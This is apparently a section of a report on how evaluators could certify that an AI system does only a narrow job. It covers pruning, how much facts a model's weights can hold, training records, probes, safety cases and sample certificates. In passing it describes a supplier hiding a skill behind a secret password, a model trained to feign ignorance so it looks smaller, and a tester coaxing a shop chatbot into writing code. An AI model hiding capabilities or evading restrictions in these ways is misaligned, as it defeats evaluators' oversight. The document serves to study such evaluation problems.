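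For these small networks, the method supports a modification claim about the one other skill that Michaud and colleagues tested, within the retraining they tried. It also starts from the skill to keep, as a method for making narrow systems should. But they did not show that it works this way on more realistic tasks.

One of those tasks was recognising even digits. They started with a network that could recognise all ten handwritten digits and tried to make a smaller one that was 97% accurate on the even ones. Pruning needed fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. The other task was predicting the text of documents containing Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python documents. For a given size and amount of data, this again gave better results than distillation or training from scratch.

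In the language model experiment, models that had lost random parts did about as well on Python after moderate retraining as models that had lost the lowest-scoring parts. If the model had contained separate sets of neurons for Python and for everything else, removing the lowest-scoring parts should have worked better. Either the skills were spread throughout the network or the scoring method failed to separate them. Michaud and colleagues favour the first explanation, but acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better.

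They also acknowledge not testing the pruned digit and language models outside the narrow task. The digit network might still have recognised a 7, and the Python model might still have answered questions about history. These results show that pruning can make a small model good at one job, but they do not support any of the three absence claims. To support one, an evaluator would have to test the pruned model on other tasks, then retrain it on them and compare it with an untrained network of the same size.

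Researchers have not settled how general models work, so it is unclear whether better pruning could produce a strong model that does only one job. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model's general competence comes from many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to keep the ones they need and remove the rest. If it comes from a single method that the model applies to everything, a narrow model may never be as good at its job as a general one. Even if the skills are separate, the shop assistant would be a hard case, because customers can describe a late parcel in countless ways, and the skills needed to understand them all are also useful for many other tasks.

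## What can training records and design show without testing?

A supplier who prunes a model or trains it to forget a capability still has to show how little of that capability remains, and an evaluator who tests the model may never find the prompt that reveals it. Some evidence does not depend on prompts. An evaluator can count the model's weights, add up the computation used to train it, read the training data and check what kinds of output the system can produce. A supplier could hide a skill so that it appears only when a prompt contains a code of eight random letters, but the number of weights would still limit how much the model could store.

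### How much a weight can hold

One million weights at 16 bits each can hold at most 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes, under any architecture. Trained models store much less, according to measurements by two groups.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could not work out one from another and had to store them all. These details come to about 47.6 bits per person. They trained language models with between 1 million and 500 million weights until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, and calculated how much the models had stored from the probabilities the models assigned to the correct details. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the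 best stored about 1 bit per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. For N strings, the amount a model has memorised is:

M = 704N − (the model's total surprise at the strings, in bits)

As Morris and colleagues added more strings, M rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is lower, perhaps partly because their models also had to learn English sentences, which their calculation did not count.

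A model with one million weights would therefore hold between 2 million and 3.6 million bits, or roughly 250 to 450 kilobytes. Suppose someone wanted a small transcriber of this size to translate single words. Linking 40,000 English words to 40,000 words in another language takes about 15.3 bits per word, or 77 kilobytes in total. The model could hold three to five such lists if it stored nothing else. Forty lists would need about 3 megabytes, more than the whole file, unless the languages had many similar words. Size can therefore rule out dozens of unlisted languages, though the model could still have learned one.

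### Why size limits facts better than skills

Each stored fact takes up more space, but a skill can be a short rule that covers any number of cases. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million 11-bit entries and takes up about 1.4 megabytes, while the rule for adding digits and carrying can be written in a few lines.

Trained networks can find such rules. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo a prime, where numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by that prime. For the prime 113, memorising the training answers would take about 43,000 bits. Some models that Song and Ye estimated were slightly too small to memorise that much still answered nearly every question correctly, including questions they had not trained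 on.

A model can also do more with the same weights if it uses them repeatedly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary models with looped ones, which pass each input through the same layers several times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per weight. But on arithmetic expressions with up to 10 operations, a two-layer model scored 21.5% with one pass through its layers and 98.1% with six. An inspector who counted only weights would have set the same limit on capability for the one-pass and six-pass versions.

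The difference between facts and skills also appears in released models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models obscure factual questions, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li reports that a 2026 model with 7 billion weights can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on a broad exam. A limit based on size may therefore stay valid for facts long after it is outdated for skills.

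Even the limit on facts is uncertain for other kinds of network. Song and Ye applied Morris and colleagues' method to their own transformers and found only 0.785 bits per weight, less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure. None of these studies measured a speech recogniser. Morris and colleagues also point out that training may not find the best possible weights, so their figure is a lower bound on what a model can hold. An absence claim needs an upper bound, and the only certain one is the size of the model's file.

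### Training computation

Training computation depends on a model's size and the amount of training data, so it is a rough measure of how much the model could have learned. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that growth in computation has improved the performance of language models more than better methods have. Differences between companies explain 14–18% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, however, some developers are up to 61 times more efficient than others. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^22 operations could match one trained with 6 × 10^23.

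Training also becomes more efficient over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today, the limit in their draft treaty, will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Below that level, the treaty leaves training unmonitored. The decline is uneven, since by the same estimate the invention of the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

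A small model distilled from a larger one also benefits from the larger model's computation, which does not appear in the small model's training record. So an evaluator should ask which other models supplied training material and report their computation too.

Low computation is still good evidence when the margin is very large. At six operations per weight for each token, training a one-million-weight model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^15 operations, less than a millionth of 10^22. A 61-fold advantage would fall far short of closing that gap, and efficiency gains of threefold a year would take about 13 years to close it.

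### What the training data could have taught

A model can't encode an arbitrary fact that its training data neither contained nor implied. If a complete record shows that the transcriber was trained only on English, an evaluator can rule out any substantial Korean vocabulary without playing it Korean recordings. The record could also expose a hidden password, because the supplier would have needed training examples that contained it.

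To use the record this way, the evaluator has to look at what the data contains, regardless of why the developer collected it. Suppose a supplier trains a small model only on a shop's past conversations with customers. Some customers will have written in Spanish, others will have asked to split a refund three ways, and an employee may have pasted in code from a broken web page. Speech recordings also contain coughs, music and traffic.

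How often a fact appears in training also affects how much of it a model retains. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text, models that saw each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much about the people as they did without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. A model may therefore retain little from incidental material that appears rarely. But when each biography began with a special marker, the loss after 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to twofold, because the models learned which text was worth storing. A web address could serve as such a marker, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a small amount of medical text if it all comes from one recognisable website.

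Records are less reliable for ruling out skills, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Whisper's training tasks included translation only into English, yet Peng and colleagues got the model to translate English speech into German.

### Limits on inputs and outputs

An image classifier with 1,000 labels answers each picture with one label, which carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. The classifier therefore can't write a program or translate a page in a single answer, whatever its weights contain. At 8 bits per character, a 1,000-character program would take at least 803 answers.

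Repeated queries remove much of this restriction. A user who sent 10,000 pictures a day could receive up to 12.5 kilobytes, if he could find pictures that made the network compute what he wanted. The limit is also better at ruling out long answers than at ruling out expertise, because a valuable answer may be very short. One bit can indicate whether a compound is poisonous, and 10 bits can identify one drug out of a thousand.

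This limit also applies only if the product returns just the label. If it gives every label's probability to four decimal places as well, each reply could carry up to about 4,800 bits, even though the probabilities must add up to 1. The shop assistant with two hundred prepared replies returns at most 7.6 bits per message. The transcriber has no useful limit of this kind, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry more than 1,500 bits.

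A system's inputs can provide firmer evidence. Suppose the transcriber's first step removes all sound above 8,000 hertz. Two recordings that differ only in ultrasonic bat calls are then identical when they reach the network. By Mahran's argument, the transcriber has to treat them alike, so it can't identify bats by those calls. Retraining the weights would not change that, although an engineer could remove the filter.

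### Looking inside the model

An interpretability probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's internal activity. An evaluator might train one to predict a speaker's emotion from the transcriber's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, that activity contains information about emotion. She should also try the same probe on the untrained twin, because a flexible probe can learn much of the task itself. Success would suggest that an engineer could fairly easily teach the transcriber to report emotions, but it would not show that the transcriber can already do so.

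A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose the transcriber represents emotion with two internal numbers, each 0 or 1. The speaker is angry if the numbers differ and calm if they match. A simple probe multiplies each number by a fixed amount, adds the results and reports anger if the total is above a threshold. The total at (0, 0) is zero, so the threshold must be at least zero to avoid a false report there. To detect anger at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each number's contribution must exceed the threshold on its own. Their sum then exceeds it too, so the probe wrongly reports anger at (1, 1). No probe of this kind can classify all four cases correctly, even though the two numbers fully determine the emotion.

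Mahran shows that a probe can prove that information is absent only if the probe preserves everything in the representation it reads. An evaluator can sometimes meet this condition by comparing the network's activity directly. If two recordings produce exactly the same numbers at a point that all the information must pass through, no later part of the network can tell them apart. This happens to the bat calls after the filtering step.

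The evaluator also has to search the right layers for stored facts. Li notes that researchers have traced individual facts to neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers, the models still stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures. The remaining attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, can evidently store facts too, so a search of the feed-forward layers alone could miss some. For looped models, the evaluator must also choose when to search. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) uses probes to measure when during looping stored knowledge becomes readable.

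### The best evidence for each system

The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how well they support a claim that the system does only its job. The value of each kind depends on the system.

| System | Strongest evidence | Useful support | Little or no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical program | Reading the rules | List of possible answers | Size; it has no training records |
| Transcriber with 1 million weights | Size | Training data, then computation | Output limits, probes |
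| Transcriber with 1.5 billion weights | Training data | Input limits | Size, computation, output limits, probes |
| Shop assistant that writes freely | None | None | All of them |
| Shop assistant with 200 prepared replies | Output limits | None | Size, computation, training data, probes |

An inspector can read the medical program's rules without losing any information, which meets Mahran's condition for proving that a capability is absent. For the transcriber, the ranking changes with size. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, its 1.5 billion weights could hold about 375 to 675 megabytes, enough for thousands of the 40,000-word lists. The evaluator therefore has to rely mainly on the training data. For the shop assistant's underlying model, size, computation and training data all suggest general competence. Only a restriction on its output can support a claim of narrowness, and that claim covers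 only the product.

Size and input limits are also the most useful evidence for the modification claim. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it ordinarily doesn't enlarge the file or restore sound that an earlier step has removed. A record of the original training data, however, becomes incomplete as soon as someone trains the model on anything else.

### What an inspector would need to see

Most of these records come from the supplier, who may have a reason to leave something out. The model's size is the easiest to check if the inspector has the weights and can confirm that the product uses the same file. She should count every weight, including those that the model uses only for some inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model that used 8.8% of its weights at a time, and it stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total number of weights. She should also read the surrounding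 code because, as Allen-Zhu and Li note, a developer could write facts directly into a model's architecture, where a count of weights would miss them.

If the supplier refuses to provide the weights, an inspector can estimate the model's size by asking it Li's factual questions, but the estimate has a 90% range of about threefold in either direction. For models that refuse many questions, the method gives only a lower bound. A supplier who wanted a large model to look small could train it to say that it didn't know the answers.

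The most important item in the training record is the starting point. If the supplier started from a general model, the record leaves out everything that model had already learned. The inspector therefore needs the random starting weights, the data in the order the supplier used it, and copies of the model saved during training. She can choose one saved copy, repeat the training that followed it, and check that the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

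An inspector could repeat the whole training run of a one-million-weight model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need six seconds in theory, and probably some minutes in practice, to do the run's 6 × 10^15 operations. A run of 10^24 operations would take the same chip more than 30 years, so an inspector with modest resources could only make spot checks.

An assessor will learn less by examining the finished model for traces of its data than by checking its training records. Morris and colleagues tried to identify training texts by looking for texts that a model predicted unusually well. They scored this method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with about 1.6 billion weights, the method scored 0.96 after training on a small dataset but only 0.55 after training on one nine times larger. The researchers expect the method to do no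 better than guessing on an average text for current language models, which train on at least 100 tokens per weight.

Li's questions are a better way to check where a language model came from. If two models give the same wrong answers to obscure questions, they may share weights or a common ancestor. An inspector could use this to find out whether a supposedly new shop model is a modified version of a known general one. The method would not work on the transcriber, which does not answer questions.

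Scher and colleagues' treaty would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips. Inspectors would also check that training runs of permitted size used only approved methods. With that access, they could compare the computation in a developer's records with what the chips had done. They might then catch an unrecorded training run, but only if it took place on chips they knew about.

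## What would a defensible certificate say, and when would it lapse?

An evaluator who has read a system's rules, counted its weights, checked its training records and run thousands of tests must still explain why this evidence supports the claim she wants to certify. Engineers in other industries have a standard way of doing this.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Developers start a safety case when they begin work on a system and maintain the case until they retire the system.

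*Safety Cases* applies the idea to AI and illustrates the main kinds of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who couldn't take the diamond even if it were unguarded. In a control argument, he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, he is free and able to steal but doesn't. The modification claim needs an inability argument because it has to hold even after someone removes the restrictions. An input claim that depends on a filter relies on a control argument. The deployment claim requires only that the system behaves well in normal use.

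Inability arguments usually concern catastrophes, but an evaluator can adapt one to narrowness by looking for tasks outside the declared scope. For the transcriber, she would have to support six statements:

1. Testers have listed the ways somebody might use the transcriber for other work, such as translation.
2. For each one, they have chosen a simpler proxy task, and a system that fails the proxy cannot do the real task.
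3. The transcriber fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on good examples.
4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the skill if the transcriber had it.
5. The transcriber will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The testers are about as good as users at finding ways to get other work out of it.

Experiments can settle the third statement, but the rest depend partly on judgment. The fourth, for example, may be false if the training examples are too few or too alike, or if they show one way of doing a task when the system could have done it another way. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning reliably reveals a capability.

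Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument in more detail, using the example claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They divide attacks into familiar and novel kinds. For the familiar kinds, they describe an attacker, a method and a target, then choose security exercises as proxy tasks. They base the pass mark on how well people of different skill levels do on the same exercises. They thus replace the broad claim that the model cannot help an amateur attack important infrastructure with the testable claim that it scored below an apprentice on a particular set of exercises.

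Nobody can write exercises for attacks that haven't been thought of yet, so for these Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a written plan for revising the safety case.

A certificate of narrowness needs a similar division between skills on the evaluator's list and all other skills. Unlisted skills are a much bigger problem here than in cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument built on a limited number of "red lines", dangerous capabilities the system must not have. An evaluator of narrowness has no such short list, so for unlisted skills she has to rely on evidence such as the model's size, training data and possible outputs.

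Goemans and colleagues also note that their template treats each claim as true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure of each of the six statements about the transcriber. If the statements are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If no two can be false at once, the chance is 70%. She would need to be about 99.2% sure of each statement to be at least 95% sure of the whole argument, however the failures are related.

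### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Three of these assumptions concern existing models: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

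A proxy task is valid only if success at it is necessary for success at the real task. For example, a transcriber's failure to translate single words does not show that it cannot translate a speech, because it might have learned common phrases whole. It could then translate "good morning, everyone" while failing on "morning", and a test of single words would miss this way of translating.

Barnett and Thiergart again treat misuse as the easier case. They see no clear way to justify these assumptions when the danger is a system acting on its own, because it might use methods no person would think of. The transcriber falls under the easier case, since it only returns text when somebody uploads a recording.

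Barnett and Thiergart say that if developers can't justify the assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests, and regulators should halt development. Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, leave some assumptions in their template unsupported, including the assumption that they have identified all the main reasons why a test might fail to bring out a capability. They acknowledge that false assumptions could invalidate the conclusion, but argue that even an imperfect case makes developers reason more carefully and helps people see exactly where they disagree.

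Either position can be reasonable for a certificate of narrowness, depending on who will use it. A buyer who reads the assumptions can decide whether they apply to her business. A law that exempts any certified system gives nobody a reason to read them, so an unsupported assumption would have the same legal effect as a proven one. Regulators who use certificates this way should follow Barnett and Thiergart, at least in refusing any claim that depends on an assumption the supplier can't justify.

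The supplier should not choose the tests alone either. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks at which the system does badly. *Safety Cases* recommends that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, and that the regulator weigh both documents. The proposal draws on Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of an RAF Nimrod crash. He wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. The independent experts could look for a skill missing from the supplier's list and try to show that the transcriber has it.

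### A certificate for the medical program

The three certificates here are short examples with invented test results. Each identifies its system by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the system's files that changes if the files change. The first covers the miniature medical program with five rules.

| Item | Certificate |
|---|---|
| System | The rule file and the program that applies the rules, with a fingerprint for each |
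| Meaning of "narrow" | The program can reach only the conclusions on a fixed list |
| Claim | Whatever a user enters, the program can identify only *Bacteroides* and *Streptococcus*, and recommend only clindamycin, penicillin and erythromycin |
| Evidence | A calculation of every conclusion the rules allow, and a review of the code that applies them |
| Effort | Three passes through the rules, with all 81 possible consultations run as a check |
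| Remaining doubt | The reviewer may have missed a fault in the code |
| Not claimed | That the advice is correct, or that nobody could add a rule |

This is the strongest of the three certificates. It supports the input claim whatever the user's skill, money or patience, because the calculation covers everything a user could enter. It also covers every conclusion outside the list, including ones the evaluator has never thought of.

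### A certificate for the transcriber

Suppose the transcriber has one million weights and its developer trained it only on English recordings. The evaluator and an independent expert agree on a list of 100 outside skills and a standard for each, such as correctly translating half the words in a sentence.

| Item | Certificate |
|---|---|
| System | The weights and surrounding code, with fingerprints; customers upload recordings and receive only text |
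| Meaning of "narrow" | The system cannot do any of the 100 listed tasks to the agreed standard |
| Claim | A customer who makes 20 attempts to use one of these skills has at most a 5% chance of success, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 1,168 trials for each skill without a success; training records; a file too small to hold dozens of extra languages |
| Effort | 116,800 test recordings, and fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples for each of three new tasks |
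| Known exceptions | An engineer can teach it to recognise emotions with 400 examples, and to tell speech from silence with 50 |
| Remaining doubt | Unlisted skills, users with better methods than the testers, and test recordings that are too much alike |

This certificate is qualified because of the emotion result from the earlier transfer test. The third statement in the inability argument is false for emotions, so the certificate can't support a general modification claim. The input claim about emotions depends entirely on the test recordings not bringing out the skill. A buyer whose customers can only upload recordings might accept that, but a hospital that planned to hold the weights and forbid any analysis of patients' moods should not accept it.

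The evaluator should publish the list of skills with the certificate. A buyer would learn very little from "passed 100 tests", because the supplier might have chosen 100 kinds of arithmetic. For the transcriber with 1.5 billion weights, the evaluator would also have to leave out the evidence based on the model's size.

### A certificate for the shop assistant

For the shop assistant, the evaluator can certify only how it behaved with ordinary customers.

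| Item | Certificate |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the assistant on the shop's website, including its model, standing instruction and filters |
| Meaning of "narrow" | Its replies deal only with products, deliveries and returns |
| Claim | From January to June 2026, it went outside this scope in fewer than 0.03% of conversations, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 10,000 conversations drawn at random from the logs, none of them outside the scope |
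| Effort | One auditor read the sample, and a tester spent a day trying to get other work out of the assistant |
| Known exceptions | The tester got a working program by asking about laptops |
| Remaining doubt | The auditor may have misjudged some replies, and future customers may behave differently |
| Not claimed | That the assistant or its model is unable to do other work |

At 2,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.03% would allow more than 200 conversations a year outside the scope. The claim also describes past use. *Safety Cases* uses the term "distribution shift" for a difference between evaluation conditions and actual use, and gives the example of users who together try harder than the evaluators to get around a model's restrictions. If one customer posts the laptop trick online, the next six months of logs could look very different.

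The "known exceptions" row is the most important part of this certificate, because a buyer would not learn about the laptop trick from the logs alone. The version that chooses from two hundred prepared replies could get a much better certificate, with an input claim like the medical program's.

### What ends a certificate

In the *Safety Cases* framework, a safety case covers a fixed period of use, and extending the period requires a new assessment. A certificate of narrowness should also have an expiry date, because people find better ways to elicit a system's skills even when the system stays the same, as they did with Whisper. *Safety Cases* recommends that independent auditors keep checking and immediately revoke a certificate if new evidence invalidates it.

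Any change to the weights, including one made by automatic learning, should suspend the certificate, because the evaluator tested a different model. *Safety Cases* describes a system that cannot develop a biological weapon when testers examine it, but later learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the missing steps. A transcriber that trained itself each night on customers' corrections could similarly start to learn a second language.

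Fine-tuning by a customer also ends the certificate for that customer's copy. The supplier can track who fine-tunes the model through an online service, but may never know if customers hold the weights. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively withdraw a model after releasing its weights, because people can copy and redistribute them. The model therefore stays in use even if an evaluator revokes the certificate, so she should require a modification claim before certifying a model whose weights the developer will publish.

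New tools and memory can give a system new abilities without changing its weights. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a web browser and lets it remember earlier conversations. The assistant can now look up a programming manual one day and use it the next. The evaluator's logs predate this ability, so they are no longer good evidence about the product. The certificate should lapse at that point, and also if the shop gives the assistant a new standing instruction.

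Somebody has to act when one of these things happens. Goemans and colleagues call for a written procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking a system offline. They also warn that harm may happen faster than people monitoring the system can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. A supplier with an exemption would have a similar incentive not to report an unexpected skill, so the duty to report should also apply to the independent auditors.

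### Joining narrow systems

A developer can also build a broad system by connecting several narrow ones. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people already work this way to achieve things that no individual could. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who learn their subjects separately and hand work to one another. AI services could do the same, with some assigning tasks to others.

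Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space where similar tasks are close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do. When a new task arrives, software represents it as a list of numbers and looks for the service whose numbers are closest. Online shops already use this method to match customers with products. If no tile covers the task, the software can pass it to a service that builds new services. Drexler concludes that an integrated set of AI services that can keep adding new services would be general artificial intelligence.

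Drexler's 2019 report is now partly dated. He doubted that a single system could generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and large language models have since covered much more of that range than the systems he described. But his argument that narrow parts can form a broad whole doesn't depend on single models staying narrow. He also regarded separate services as a safer way to get the benefits of general AI, and did not present them as a way around a law.

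The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 services, a task can pass through three of them in order in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 ways, counting repeats. Many of these make no sense; a chess program, for example, can't use a transcript. But a buyer could not learn from 20 separate certificates what the useful combinations could do. The six-step method in *Safety Cases* allows for this by assessing each part of a system alone and then how the parts could cause harm together.

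Some claims about a system remain true after someone connects it to other software. The medical program's certificate covers every possible input, so the program can still recommend only three drugs when another program enters the answers. The shop assistant's certificate depends on who sends the messages. If another company's software starts sending it 10,000 messages an hour, a sample of ordinary customers no longer represents its users. The transcriber's certificate covers a customer who makes 20 attempts, and a program could make that many in seconds.

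When a certified narrow system is connected to another system, the combination needs its own certificate. Suppose a company sends the transcriber's output to a general language model and converts the reply to speech. The transcriber is as narrow as before, but a caller can now ask the product for a recipe or a translation. If a treaty exempts narrow systems, inspectors would also have to watch for a developer who obtains exemptions for 20 systems and then connects them.

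### Approving changes in advance

If every change ended a certificate, suppliers would either apply for new ones constantly or stop improving their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Its solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes changes before making them.

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the planned changes to a device, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA reviews and approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that departures from the plan, and most changes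 to the plan itself, require a new submission. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes for devices, and that any change must stay within the device's intended use.

A similar plan for the transcriber might allow the supplier to retrain it each month on up to 500 hours of new English recordings. The number of weights, the form of output and the source of the recordings would have to stay the same. Before each release, the supplier would repeat the tests for all 100 outside skills and send the results to the evaluator. Adding a second language would require a new certificate. For the medical program, the supplier could change the rules freely as long as an automatic calculation showed that the list of possible conclusions had not changed. That would be practical even with dozens of rule changes a week,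 provided the rule language was simple enough to check.

The plan would need two precautions against a series of small changes. The first is to compare each version with the one the evaluator originally certified. If the supplier compared each version only with last month's and allowed translation accuracy to rise by one percentage point each time, accuracy could rise by 12 points in a year. The second is to make the tests stricter when there will be many versions. If twelve monthly versions all had an unacceptable skill and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

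The FDA's plans are good evidence that a regulator can approve future changes and still limit them, but weaker evidence that a regulator could do this for narrowness. The FDA considers whether a device remains safe and effective for its intended use, which a manufacturer can test on the relevant patients. For a certificate of narrowness, the supplier has to test for skills outside the intended use, so the plan can be no more reliable than the original list of skills and the other evidence that the system lacks them.

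### Narrow systems that cause harm

A certificate of narrowness does not show that a system is safe. MYCIN's advice on cholera stayed within infectious disease, but following it could have killed the patient. Even if an evaluator correctly certified that the program recommended only antibiotics, a hospital would still need other evidence before relying on its advice.

A narrow system can also be dangerous because it does its intended task well. In 2022, researchers who used an AI model to search for new medicines reported that it could also propose highly toxic compounds when they changed what it searched for. The model did not need to learn a new subject, because it already had to estimate how harmful a compound might be in order to avoid harmful medicines. Somebody with a different aim could use the same estimates to search for poisons.

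Both searches could fall within a declared scope of "designing molecules". An evaluator might find that the model could not hold a conversation, write a program or translate a sentence, even after extensive fine-tuning. Her certificate would be accurate, but a regulator worried about poisons would need a separate safety case covering which molecules the model can design, who can use it and what they can ask it to look for.
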